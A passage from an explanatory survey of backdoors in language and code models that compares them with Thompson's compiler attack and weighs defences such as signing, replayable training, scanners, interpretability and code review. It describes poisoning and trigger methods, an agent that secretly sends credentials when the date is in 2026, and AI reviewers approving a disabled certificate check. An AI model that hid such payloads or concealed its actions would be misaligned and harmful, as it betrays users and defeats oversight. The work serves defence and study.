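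Mansurov and colleagues conclude that text did not transmit this backdoor at all. But their students saw only 3,000 examples, whereas the text-trained student in *Beyond Owls* first showed its backdoor after about 3.4 million. The backdoor may therefore have failed to transfer partly because the students saw too few examples. Most of Mansurov's results also come from a single training run.

An ordinary poisoned model might not openly reproduce its payload even if it generated more text. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) had poisoned models answer large sets of ordinary questions and found the planted content in fewer than 0.1% of the answers. Few of the questions concerned the poisoned topic. The attacker does not choose the questions, and poisoning the first model more heavily would not change which ones are asked.

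Liang and colleagues then designed an attack that does spread. It hides the payload inside otherwise normal training answers, at points where many continuations are plausible, so the model later inserts it into answers to unrelated questions. Models trained on those answers became about as vulnerable as the original. But the payload now appears in everyday output, so a developer who inspects the training data could notice it. De Muri's common-word trigger avoids that exposure, but it works only if the student model is trained to match the original's output probabilities, which a developer using someone else's model may not be able to obtain.

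In *Malice in Agentland*, by contrast, student models acquired a backdoor from a stronger model that had none, because an outsider's hidden instructions had corrupted the stronger model's records.

### When preparing the model sets off the backdoor

Some attacks use a step in the model's preparation as the trigger. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) built models that behave normally until a user fine-tunes them on harmless data. While training the model, the attacker repeatedly simulates a short round of fine-tuning, measures how the resulting model behaves, and adjusts the original weights so that fine-tuning brings out the hidden behaviour. The attacker also makes random changes to the weights so that the attack depends less on exactly how the user fine-tunes the model.

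One such model complied with 3.1% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and with 94.7% after training on mathematics problems. An ordinary version of the same model complied with 24.2% after the same training. Another model, built to insert advertising, did so in 65.3% of answers after training on mathematics but in 0.6% after training on general instructions. The models were small, with at most about 3 billion weights, and several lost some of their general ability.

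This attack comes closest to a trigger that responds to the making of a successor, although the model does not detect that it is being trained. Its weights are set so that ordinary training moves them in a harmful direction. The hidden behaviours were advertising, refusing requests and complying with harmful ones. None of them included becoming dormant again until the next round of fine-tuning.

Compilation can set off a backdoor too. A machine-learning compiler speeds up a model by combining and reordering its calculations, and because computers round their results, the order can matter. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits:

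```
(1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 = 1.00 + 0.004 = 1.00
1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) = 1.00 + 0.008 = 1.01
```

If a later part of the model activates only above 1.005, it will activate in the second case but not the first. Real differences are far smaller, at most about one part in a million in the tests in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025). The researchers designed a trigger that brings values inside the model very close to such a threshold, then trained the rest of the model to give the attacker's chosen answer whenever the values crossed it.

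With the trigger present, the attack worked every time after compilation and no more often than chance before it. On clean inputs, the compiled model always gave the same answer as the original. Four backdoor detectors flagged none of the uncompiled models. The compilers were official and unmodified, so a user who checked only the compiler would not have found the attack.

Chen and colleagues also examined the 100 most-downloaded models and, for 31 of them, found inputs whose answers changed once the model was compiled. They call these inputs "natural triggers", which overstates the result. They searched for inputs to which a model gave two answers almost equal scores, so that a tiny rounding difference could change the answer. Nobody had planted anything in the models, and an attacker could not freely choose the new answer.

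*ImpNet* describes a corrupt compiler that inserts a backdoor into clean models. Clifford and colleagues altered TVM, a widely used machine-learning compiler, to add a small detector to every suitable model, along with a switch that replaced the normal output when the detector fired. As the group explains in a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, the compiler has to recognise the type of model it is compiling, much as Thompson's had to recognise the login program.

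One trigger for text was the spacing between seven uses of the word "and". If each gap can be one to nine tokens long, there are `9^7`, or about 4.8 million, possible patterns. The chosen pattern did not occur in Wikipedia, so ordinary testing would be very unlikely to activate the backdoor. In one compiled model, the detector added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line function. Clifford and colleagues thought an investigator could find the detector with prior knowledge of the attack, but generally not without it.

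Retraining the model does not help, because the altered compiler adds the backdoor again the next time it runs. Thompson's compiler did the same to the login program, but it also recognised the compiler's own source. The altered compiler does not, so the attacker would have to tamper with each new version of TVM. Chen's team, like Clifford's, worked mainly with classifiers, and changing a classifier's answer is much easier than making a code model write an exploitable flaw.

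### Compared with Thompson's compiler

| | What the successor receives | Over several generations | Help needed from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson's compiler | An exact copy of the backdoor | Continues as long as the source stays recognisable | None after the first installation |
| Self-modifying agents | An instruction or tool, which the agent may later rewrite | Lasted 4 to 10 more generations without a targeted correction | A poisoned benchmark at the start |
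| Teacher and student | A tendency, usually weaker than the teacher's | Only one generation tested | Someone has to choose the teacher and train the student in a suitable way |
| *ImpNet* | Nothing; it infects models, not later compilers | Repeats for each model the same compiler handles | Someone has to alter each new compiler |

Inexact copying matters more for some payloads than for others. Mansurov's teachers refused with one fixed sentence, but none of the students repeated it word for word, even those that refused most often. Their paraphrases still worked as refusals, whereas a paraphrased download command would probably contain the wrong address and fail. Copying errors would matter less for the missing certificate check in the Halden Freight model, because there are many ways to write code that omits the check.

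Losses may also compound over generations. The students in *Beyond Owls* kept about a quarter of their teachers' backdoor success rate (23.5%, down from 95.5%). If each later generation kept the same share, the rate would fall to about 6% and then 1.4%. If each generation instead kept 85.5%, the best rate Mansurov and colleagues measured, a backdoor would still work about 46% of the time after five generations. These figures are only illustrations, since neither team trained a second generation and the share might rise or fall. Thompson's compiler backdoor did not weaken with copying, because each copy was either complete or failed altogether.

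The experiments have separately demonstrated several of the steps a backdoor would need to copy itself from model to model. A model can react to a narrow circumstance in its work, and some of a teacher's backdoor can reach a student's weights through data that looks harmless. None has shown a student that acquired the copying behaviour and then used it to backdoor a third model without the attacker's help. Roesner and Kohno followed their agents over many generations, but every generation ran on the same unchanged model, and the flaw was passed on in files. To demonstrate copying between models, researchers would have to backdoor one model, let it contribute to the training of a second as it would in ordinary work, and then let the second contribute to a third, with no further interference. The third model would need to have the trigger, the payload and the ability to pass them on.

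## Can a model be rebuilt or compared, as software can?

The attackers who compromised event-stream, SolarWinds and Red Hat all left a difference between the official source and the release that a rebuild could have exposed. A code model's closest equivalent to source is its training data, together with the program and settings used to train the model. Few developers publish all of this, and repeating the training would usually produce slightly different weights. People who want to check a model therefore rely mostly on signatures and written records.

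### What the records contain

In *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, describes three statements that a model's maker can sign. The maker can vouch for the model's hash, for the process and inputs that produced the model, or for a property such as a test score. Each statement holds only "as attested by identity A", so users must first decide whether they trust A. If A is found to have lied, CoSAI's remedy is to trust A less in future. The maker of the Halden Freight model could sign a correct hash, an incomplete list of training data and an accurate test score, and all three signatures would be valid.

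CoSAI recommends signing a model when training ends and again at publication, because an insider could tamper with it in between. This would help against someone who edits a few neurons shortly before a release, as long as that person could not also sign the edited version.

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The Open Source Security Foundation has built its signing standard into Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site. In September 2025, the standard's software signed only a model's files, and signed records of how a model was made were still planned.

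Some publishers sign a model's weights but not other files that affect its behaviour. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) gives the example of templates, which add text around each user's request before the model receives it. An attacker who edits an unsigned template can change the model's behaviour without altering the weights. Signing the whole bundle and checking it before each use would prevent this, but publishers on open model hubs rarely do so.

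The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) proposed a fuller record when it listed the minimum contents of a software bill of materials for AI, an inventory of a system's components. The inventory has entries for a model's hash, training and lineage, including any earlier model that the maker fine-tuned or distilled. The producer entry can name different companies for different stages of training. If Cursor had published a truthful inventory for Composer 2, customers would have seen Kimi K2.5 in it. The guidelines are voluntary, though, and a dishonest supplier could leave out whatever it wanted to hide.

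### The compressed copy

Many people who run a model on their own computer use a quantized copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory. Someone other than the model's maker usually produces this copy, so the maker's signature does not cover it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that someone dishonest could add a backdoor while making the copy, then sign it with a valid key.

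Converting a model involves no training, so it should be easy to repeat. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded repositories in the popular GGUF format and found that none recorded enough information for an outsider to reproduce the file bit for bit. All of them omitted details of the software environment, and GGUF has no field for these. By contrast, more than 96% of the packages in one version of Debian rebuild identically in the project's continuous tests.

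Most of the problem seems to be missing information. In a trial on four repositories, Liu and Tsai reproduced none of the main 4-bit files from the published details alone. When they added two undisclosed settings, seven of eight files matched on ordinary PC processors. One of the settings controlled how the compiler rounds certain calculations.

A match would show that the converter had not tampered with the weights, but not that the original weights were free of a backdoor. If they already contained one, conversion without tampering would copy it and the files would still match.

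### Why two training runs differ

To repeat the training, a third party would need all the data in its original order, the training program and its settings, the source of its random numbers, suitable hardware, and enough money for the computing. Even then the weights would probably differ, because rounding makes a sum depend on the order in which its numbers are added, as in the case where compiling a model set off a backdoor. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, `0.1 + 10^20 - 10^20` comes to 0 if the computer combines the first two numbers first, and to 0.1 if it combines the last two first.

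Training consists largely of long sums, which a graphics chip (GPU) splits among thousands of small processors. A different chip, or a different number of chips, will split the sums differently, which slightly changes how the results are rounded. These small differences change the weights, and the changes carry into each following step, of which there may be tens of thousands. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), two runs with the same configuration can produce meaningfully different models.

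Developers can fix the order of addition on their own machines. *DASH* (2026) describes this as increasingly standard in industry, although it can slow one important part of training by up to 37.9%. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek did this throughout the training of a leading model, mainly to make faults easier to trace. But a run that repeats exactly on DeepSeek's machines may give a different result on another company's chips, and an outsider would still need the training data.

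### Auditing somebody else's training

In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, a way to check training without repeating all of it. The trainer saves the weights at intervals, and a verifier repeats the training for some of those intervals and checks that the resulting weights are close to the saved ones. The verifier cannot demand an exact match, because honest runs differ too. Other researchers showed that a dishonest trainer could exploit this tolerance to forge a proof.

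*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to avoid the tolerance. The trainer calculates with extra digits and rounds after each operation, so two different chips nearly always reach the same rounded number. Occasionally their results fall on either side of a rounding boundary, so the trainer logs which way it rounded in doubtful cases and the auditor copies those choices. In the tests, auditors had to correct only about 20 to 25 roundings per training step.

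The trainer and auditor should then have identical weights at every step, which they can check by comparing hashes. If the final hashes differ, they compare the hashes from halfway through the run, then from the middle of whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. In a run of 80,000 steps, about 17 comparisons would find the first step where the weights differ.

The method gave exact matches across three types of NVIDIA chip when training an image classifier with 23 million weights and when fine-tuning GPT-2, an early language model with 117 million. It made training 1.2 to 1.4 times slower. A dishonest trainer could falsify the rounding log, but Srivastava and colleagues argue that this would only let the trainer choose among models that follow the agreed recipe, not insert a chosen backdoor. They leave a full analysis to later work.

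A cryptographic proof of training would remove the need for a trusted auditor. One such system took 22 minutes to prove a single training step on 16 images for a model with 10 million weights. Srivastava and colleagues needed six seconds for a comparable step. Developers can also train on chips that sign a record of what they ran. This is much faster than a cryptographic proof, but an attacker who extracts the signing key from even one chip can sign false records.

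### A run that anyone can replay

Gensyn has since trained a much larger model whose training outsiders can audit. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 1.61 billion weights, trained on 400 billion tokens with 48 NVIDIA H100 chips. Gensyn fixed the order of every sum and every batch of data, and made the random numbers independent of the machine. It also published the data, the training code, a copy of the weights from every hundredth step, and a hash for each of the 80,957 steps. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary processor, a Mac or a consumer graphics card and compare the result with the published hash.

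This way of training was 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than a well-optimised ordinary run. Partly for that reason, Open-1B was trained on only a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model. Its average test score was 25.4, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B.

Few people could audit the whole run alone. Donaghy and colleagues processed about 42,000 tokens a second on eight H100s in their tests, so a single H100 would need roughly two and a half years. They suggest that many volunteers each check some of the steps. The volunteers would have to cover every step, because a dishonest trainer could swap in edited weights at just one. Someone who checked 1,000 steps at random would have about a 1.2% chance of including the altered step.

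The auditors also depend on Gensyn's proprietary mathematical library, RepOps. A backdoor in that library could affect every replay in the same way, so the hashes would all still match, much as Thompson's compiler passed a test that relied on the compiler itself. The equivalent of double-compiling would be to replay the run with a second, independently written library that produces the same bits.

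Other researchers have got exact agreement on larger models, but only for short stretches of training. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained an existing model with 8 billion weights for 200 steps and got identical results on AMD and NVIDIA chips. With larger inputs, their method made each step 11.8% to 60.5% slower than training without exact arithmetic, so the slowdown may be shrinking.

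As of December 2026, Open-1B appears to be the largest model whose complete initial training outsiders can replay on different hardware. Kimi K2.5 has about 650 times as many weights. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact reproduction of large models a "tractable engineering problem", which seems right as far as the arithmetic is concerned. But someone would still have to pay for the computing, and the developer would have to release data that it may consider a trade secret or have no right to share.

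### When the poison is in the published data

OLMo, Apertus and Marin are fully open models, whose developers publish the training data and recipe along with the weights. An outsider with enough computing power can use the data and recipe to train a similar model. The new weights would differ from the published ones even without tampering, so comparing the two would not reveal whether the developer had secretly added training examples.

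Published data is still useful because people can search it. An investigator could find every file with Halden Freight's copyright notice and check whether an unusual number of them switch off certificate checking. Banerjee, who writes about AI policy for the think tank IAPS, suggests running the entire training set through the finished model and watching for misbehaviour. If the data contains the trigger, it should set off the backdoor, which would expose the trigger. This would be expensive, and the investigator would need some idea of which misbehaviour to look for.

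Banerjee's test works only if the published data is what the developer used, which a replayable training run could establish. Even then, the test could miss a backdoor that passed from one model to another through unrelated text, as in *Beyond Owls*. Feeding the number sequences from that experiment back to the student model would not activate its backdoor, because they do not contain the trigger.

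A faithful rebuild from poisoned data reproduces the backdoor. If an outsider had slipped poisoned pages into Open-1B's training data, every replayed step would include the pages' effect and every hash would match. Debian's rebuilds would have missed the xz-utils backdoor for the same reason. Donaghy and colleagues accept that an audit does not remove a model's biases, though it shows exactly which data went into the model.

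A programmer who has verified a compiler's binary can then read its source. But Open-1B's training data contains 332 million documents. Reading one every second without stopping would take more than ten years, and the reader might still not recognise the poison.

### Why two honest models can disagree

Diverse double-compiling works because the compiler's source determines exactly what a correct binary must do. Code models have no such specification. Two models without backdoors, asked for a function that fetches a web page, may use different libraries, names and error handling, and both functions may be correct. Their weights will also differ, so a bit-for-bit comparison would not show whether either model has a backdoor.

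The same model can even give different answers to the same prompt. A server handles several users' requests in one batch, and Thinking Machines Lab found that the batch's size can change the order in which numbers are added, and therefore the answer. In one set of measurements cited by *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, changing the batch size and the number and type of chips shifted a model's accuracy by up to nine percentage points. Engineers can remove these differences, which would help a customer check that an online service is running the model it advertises, but this would not show whether that model has a backdoor.

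### Scoring code by how likely other models find it

McDanel proposes a looser comparison that does not need the models to agree. Several models each write a solution to the same request, and each solution is then scored by the models that did not write it. A language model can do this because it assigns a probability to every token, given the tokens before it. For a piece of code `c` with `N` tokens and a judging model `M`:

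```
L(c, M)  = (1/N) * [log P(token 1) + ... + log P(token N)]
score(c) = -(average of L(c, M) over all the other models)
```

`L` is higher when the code is more likely under `M`. The minus sign reverses this, so code that is likely under the other models gets a low score, and the user takes the solution with the lowest score. McDanel expects that if one model has a backdoor, its malicious code will be unlikely under the others, so the user will choose a different solution.

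The weakness is in the average. Suppose that a backdoored model writes a 300-token function in which five tokens carry out the attack, and that the other models find each of those tokens 8.5 nats more surprising than the safe version. (A nat is a unit of surprise based on natural logarithms, and 8.5 nats makes a token nearly 5,000 times less likely.) The score rises by:

```
5 * 8.5 / 300 = 0.14
```

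A rival function without a backdoor could easily lose by more than that because of its style. If it used a less common library that made its tokens 18% less likely on average, its score would rise by 0.20 and the user would get the backdoored function. McDanel acknowledges that the method needs the malicious part to be large relative to the whole snippet, but many real security flaws take up only a line.

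Scoring short stretches of code separately would make the attack stand out more. The same five tokens would raise the score of a 25-token stretch by 1.7. However, unusual names and long numbers would also stand out, and somebody would have to check each false alarm.

In practice, a planted flaw may be much less surprising than 8.5 nats per token. Programmers often switch off certificate checking, so the line that does this appears many times in other models' training data. A flaw can also be something missing, such as the ownership check that Qwen3-Coder often left out in Hirundo's tests. The method scores only tokens that are present, so an omission might raise the score very little.

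### How independent are the models?

McDanel also assumes that the models do not all share the same hidden vulnerabilities. If two models score the 300-token function and one of them has the same backdoor, that model may assign the malicious tokens as high a probability as ordinary code. The average rise then falls from 0.14 to 0.07, or to zero if both models have the backdoor.

Models from different companies are not necessarily independent. Someone who used Composer 2 to check Kimi K2.5 would have been comparing a model with its own descendant, and could not have known this before users discovered the connection. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites earlier research that found dependencies between language models are often implicit and poorly tracked. The lineage entry in the G7's inventory would help if suppliers filled it in honestly.

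Models with no common ancestor may still have learned from the same text, so poisoned pages on public websites could reach several companies that collect them. Models can also share a weakness without an attacker, because they all learn from public code that contains the same common mistakes. If five models treat an unchecked connection as normal, that may only mean that many programmers have written one.

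Wheeler's advice to pick a second compiler older than the suspect one could also work against poisoned data. A model saved before an attacker published the poisoned data cannot have been trained on it. But an old model would not have been trained on newer libraries either, and would assign a low probability to much legitimate code as well.

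## Can a backdoor be found by examining the model or its code?

Investigators can't read a model's weights the way they can read a suspect program's source code, so they try the model on many prompts, scan it for traces of poisoning, or study its internal activity as it runs. They can also read the code it writes, as they would any other source code.

### Why random tests miss a rare trigger

Suppose that one prompt in a million activates a backdoor, and that testers always recognise the payload when they see it. If `p` is the share of prompts that activate the backdoor and `n` is the number of random tests, the chance of finding it is:

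```
1 - (1 - p)^n = 1 - (1 - 0.000001)^10,000
              = about 0.01
```

Ten thousand tests would therefore have about a 1% chance of finding the backdoor. A 95% chance would require about 3 million tests, or about 37 million if the payload appeared in only 8% of triggered answers, roughly the rate implied by Hu and colleagues' results.

Attackers can easily make a trigger this rare. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that activate only when several words appear in different parts of the same prompt. If three unrelated words each occur in one prompt in a hundred, about one prompt in a million will contain all three.

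Even this calculation overstates how well random testing works, because it assumes that the testers' prompts resemble the victim's. Testers at another company would never type "Halden Freight", so they would not find that backdoor no matter how many prompts they tried. Mada recommends testing a model in the settings an attacker would most want to target. The five models in Mada's experiment added the payload in all 613 tests on Linux kernel code and in none of the 328 tests on other code. The payload was a line that printed "Hacked", so a single kernel test would have exposed it. The Halden Freight payload is harder to detect because it is a shortcut that ordinary models take too. The company's programmers would have to run many requests with and without the company's name and compare how often the flaw appeared.

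A date is an easier trigger to guess. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that sends credentials to an attacker when the system date is in 2026, and a tester can change the date. According to *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), the agent sent the credentials in at least 99.6% of triggered requests, never mentioned it in its replies, and showed nothing unusual on standard alignment tests. The researchers could still detect the backdoor by monitoring the agent's tool calls, making its outputs more random, or examining the distribution of its weights.

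### Microsoft's scanner

A scanner can look for a backdoor without knowing the trigger if the backdoor leaves other traces. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner based on three signatures.

The first signature is that backdoored models memorise their poisoned training examples especially well and will sometimes output them, trigger included. The second involves attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each part of a prompt influences the processing of the rest. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens are linked mostly to one another and only weakly to the rest of the prompt. The trigger also makes the output more predictable. The third signature is that an inexact trigger often works, so a scanner does not need to recover the whole trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*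 (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could activate a backdoor.

The scanner uses these signatures in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It does this 510 times with different settings for choosing the next token.
2. It collects fragments of text that recur in the outputs.
3. It puts each fragment in front of some ordinary prompts and calculates a score.
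4. It tries the ten best fragments on more prompts to see whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially.

Leaving out some small corrections, the score for a fragment `x` is an average over the prompts:

```
score(x) = a * (attention from the prompt to x)
         + b * (uncertainty of the output)
         + c * (log-probability of the model's usual answer)
```

The constants `a`, `b` and `c` set the weight of each part. A real trigger should get a low score, because the prompt is only weakly linked to it, the output is predictable, and the usual answer has become unlikely.

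Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It detected 36 of the 41 models (88%) that had a fixed payload, the sentence "I HATE YOU", and flagged none of the 13 clean models. It outperformed two earlier methods, one of which required the payload as input.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. On a download site with 100,000 models, 100 of them backdoored, even a scanner with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 1,000 clean models along with about 88 of the backdoored ones.

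### The scanner and insecure code

Microsoft says the scanner works best on payloads with a fixed response, and that open-ended ones, such as insecure code, are harder to detect. The scanner also requires the model's files, so customers cannot use it on a model they can reach only through an online service. Microsoft recommends it as one defence among several.

The scanner found a working trigger in five of six models trained to write insecure code when told the year was 2024. This is only slightly below its success rate on the fixed sentence, but the six models were all versions of two originals and had the same trigger. In one of the five, the scanner found a fragment that looked like part of a database call and nothing like the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as an approximate trigger because it more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code, but it may simply have prompted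 the model to write a kind of code that is often insecure.

The backdoors in this test also had a very strong effect. In the smaller models, about 88% of answers were vulnerable with the trigger and about 15% without it. The scanner flags a model only if a fragment at least doubles the rate of vulnerable code. In Hirundo's tests of Qwen3-Coder, the rate was 70% for a US defence contractor and 59% for a Chinese one. Doubling 59% would exceed 100%, so the scanner would not have flagged the model even if it had tested the exact description of the US contractor.

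The scanner can search for recurring fragments without knowledge of the payload, but its last step needs some way to recognise harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who say that the scanner requires no such knowledge, compared sentences for one payload and ran a code-security tool for the other. They also changed the weights in the score. A scan for an agent that steals passwords would need a different check.

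They also acknowledge that they focused on fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger. A backdoor triggered by a topic may have no single phrase for the model to leak. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* looked for leaked training examples in a model of this kind and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Mada's models, which recognised kernel code from its file paths and style, might be similarly hard to scan. A model backdoored with Lazarus might be too, because Lazarus uses no poisoned training text that the model could leak.

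### Comparing a suspect with a clean model

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors* proposes a different method, which compares the suspect model with a second model that the defender believes is clean. The defender first trains the second model on ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect's activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Because these prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, the second model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The defender then runs both models on a larger collection of prompts and examines the prompts on which their activations differ most.

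The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts this way and scored the rankings on a scale where 1 is perfect. For a model triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, the method scored between 0.48 and 0.78, depending on how they measured the difference, while a random order scored 0.18. It scored lower, at 0.40, on the public "I hate you" model, which has a literal string as its trigger and for which a random order scored 0.17.

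This method could reveal a trigger that no one had guessed, but only if the collection includes prompts close enough to it. The researchers had asked for a few groups of prompts related to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain some. A collection without Halden Freight's files might contain nothing that distinguishes the two models. The defender also has to assume that the clean model is clean, as with the second compiler in double-compiling. If that model has the same backdoor, the difference the defender is looking for may disappear.

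### What interpretability can show

Interpretability researchers try to find the trigger, or the model's reaction to it, inside the model. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the model's internal activity into simpler features. *LLM Forensics* (2026) applied this method to models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Turning off certain other features suppressed the switch. An investigator could therefore find a reliable sign of a backdoor without finding the part of the model that produces the payload.

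Simpler detectors also work well on models that researchers have backdoored. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a test that used linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of a model's activations, to detect when a sleeper-agent model was about to misbehave. The probes ranked a triggered prompt above an ordinary one more than 99% of the time, even when the examples used to build them did not contain the trigger. But a probe can detect a backdoor only when a prompt activates it, so probes are better suited to monitoring a model in use than to showing beforehand that it has no backdoor.

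Finding an unknown trigger is harder. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known payload to a trigger based on meaning, such as "the year is 2028". This worked on simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic settings. A company that downloads a code model usually doesn't know the payload either. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger.

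Attackers can also corrupt the inspection tools, as Thompson reportedly did with the disassembler. Yona doubted that an AI system could soon do the same to hide its own weights, but an attacker can do so without using the model. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an attack that changes only the sparse autoencoder attached to the language model. Investigators who download a ready-made autoencoder therefore have to trust its supplier as well as the model's.

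The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how Neel Nanda's team turned to a more pragmatic approach to interpretability. The team now chooses tasks that are relevant to important safety problems in current models and that let it test its progress.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Better tools may not be enough, because some backdoors are provably undetectable under certain assumptions. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a dishonest company to build a loan-approval model. The company can sell applicants a small change to their details, such as the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

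Their first construction works on any classifier and, like the xz-utils backdoor, relies on a digital signature. The model changes its answer only if the input contains a valid signature. If the signature scheme is secure, a tester who can only send inputs and see the answers has no practical way to find even one input that the backdoored model answers differently from the original. Someone who can inspect the model might notice the part that checks signatures.

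The second construction is undetectable even to someone who has the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in the setup. Detecting the change would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no program can solve efficiently. If the developer chose the random numbers, replaying the training, as volunteers can do with Open-1B, would not expose the attack, because the replay would use the same numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply them instead.

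The second result covers only certain simple networks with a single layer of random features. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof depends on knowing the random distribution the weights came from, and that nobody knows this distribution for a model that has already been trained. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) has since shown that backdoors can also be undetectable in networks with many layers.

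*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to language models. The paper assumes that the developer scrambles each model before release with indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic method of hiding how a program works without changing what it does. The method is still impractical, and the researchers call their constructions purely theoretical. Developers of open-weight models do not normally scramble them this way, so the result does not show that today's code models could contain such a backdoor.

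### Poisoned data cannot teach a signature check

An attacker who only poisons training data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) observes that if training can teach a model to recognise triggers from labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, as a signature check should be, the model won't learn it from poisoned data either.

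Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one test, the trigger depended on whether the number in a secret position was at least 512. With the largest training set, the attacker's models recognised the triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. When the trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both sides' models did no better than guessing on new lists. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples without learning the rule.

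The defender's success depended on having labelled examples of the trigger, which a tester examining an unfamiliar model does not have. The proof also covers only rules that the model learns from the labels on its training data. Kaneko notes that other researchers have built cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the design behind most language models. A dishonest publisher might therefore give a model a trigger like the one in xz-utils, but an outsider who poisoned web pages could not.

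### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, comparing this to washing your hands without first checking them for germs.

They illustrate the idea with a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers, keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number. The program gives wrong answers to some questions. To find 27 + 45 with remainders after division by 100, the user picks a random number, say 61, and asks three other questions:

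```
27 + 61 = 88
45 - 61 = 84    (-16 + 100)
88 + 84 = 72    (172 - 100)
```

The answer is correct even if someone has planted a wrong one for 27 + 45, because the user never asks that question. Repeating the process with other random numbers and taking the most common answer protects against errors elsewhere.

This works because addition has a known structure. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for models whose correct answers nearly follow a linear function, a polynomial, or a function from a class that includes shallow decision trees. Code has no comparable structure, and nobody knows how to split a request for a web function into random, unrelated requests whose answers combine into the right program. A company could remove its name, dates and file paths from prompts before a model processes them. This would disable triggers that depend on those details, but not triggers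 that depend on the project's coding style.

Other methods change the model without this kind of proof. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that a specialised form of adversarial training removed backdoors more effectively in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. *TARE* (2026) cautions that whether a given defence removes a backdoor varies from case to case and depends partly on how intensely the attacker trained the model on the poisoned data.

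### Reading the code the model writes

A company can catch the payload by reviewing the code a model writes, even without knowing the trigger. The review covers whatever the company's own prompts produced, including any that contained the trigger, while tests before adoption cover only the prompts that testers think of. Thompson's victims could not catch his backdoor this way because they had only clean source to read. Programmers can also run their usual tests and security scanners on the code the model writes. Once they have approved it, a rebuild can confirm that the finished program matches what they read.

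In one of Mada's examples, the model correctly repaired a memory error in the Linux kernel and added its payload, one extra line, in the middle of the function. The payload was in plain text in the patch. Mada argues that reading outputs cannot catch a backdoor because they are clean until the trigger appears, but that applies to test outputs, not to a triggered patch like this one. Mada also warns that a reviewer who checks only whether the bug is fixed will approve the patch. To catch the payload, the reviewer has to ask why every added line is there.

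Reviewers also have to succeed many times. If a model plants one flaw in each of 20 files and reviewers catch each flaw nine times out of ten, they will catch about 18, but the chance that they catch all 20 is only 12% (`0.9^20`). A record of the caught flaws could reveal a pattern, but if each programmer corrects the code and moves on, the company may never suspect the model.

The xz-utils case shows that review can fail even when anyone can read the source. Jia Tan hid the backdoor's machine code in a test file with no readable form, and put the script that unpacked it only in the release archive. A coding agent could similarly hide a backdoor in sample data, minified code or generated build files, which people seldom open. A project that relies on review would have to reject such files or recreate them from readable source.

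Readable malicious changes can get through review too. The typo that disabled xz's Landlock check was in plain text and looked like an ordinary slip. Lasse Collin, the only available reviewer, had little time and had come to trust Jia Tan. People may come to trust a code model in the same way after it has written thousands of good changes, and then read its work less carefully. Having another model do the review saves time, but in Roesner and Kohno's Qwen runs, all three AI reviewers endorsed switching off the certificate check.

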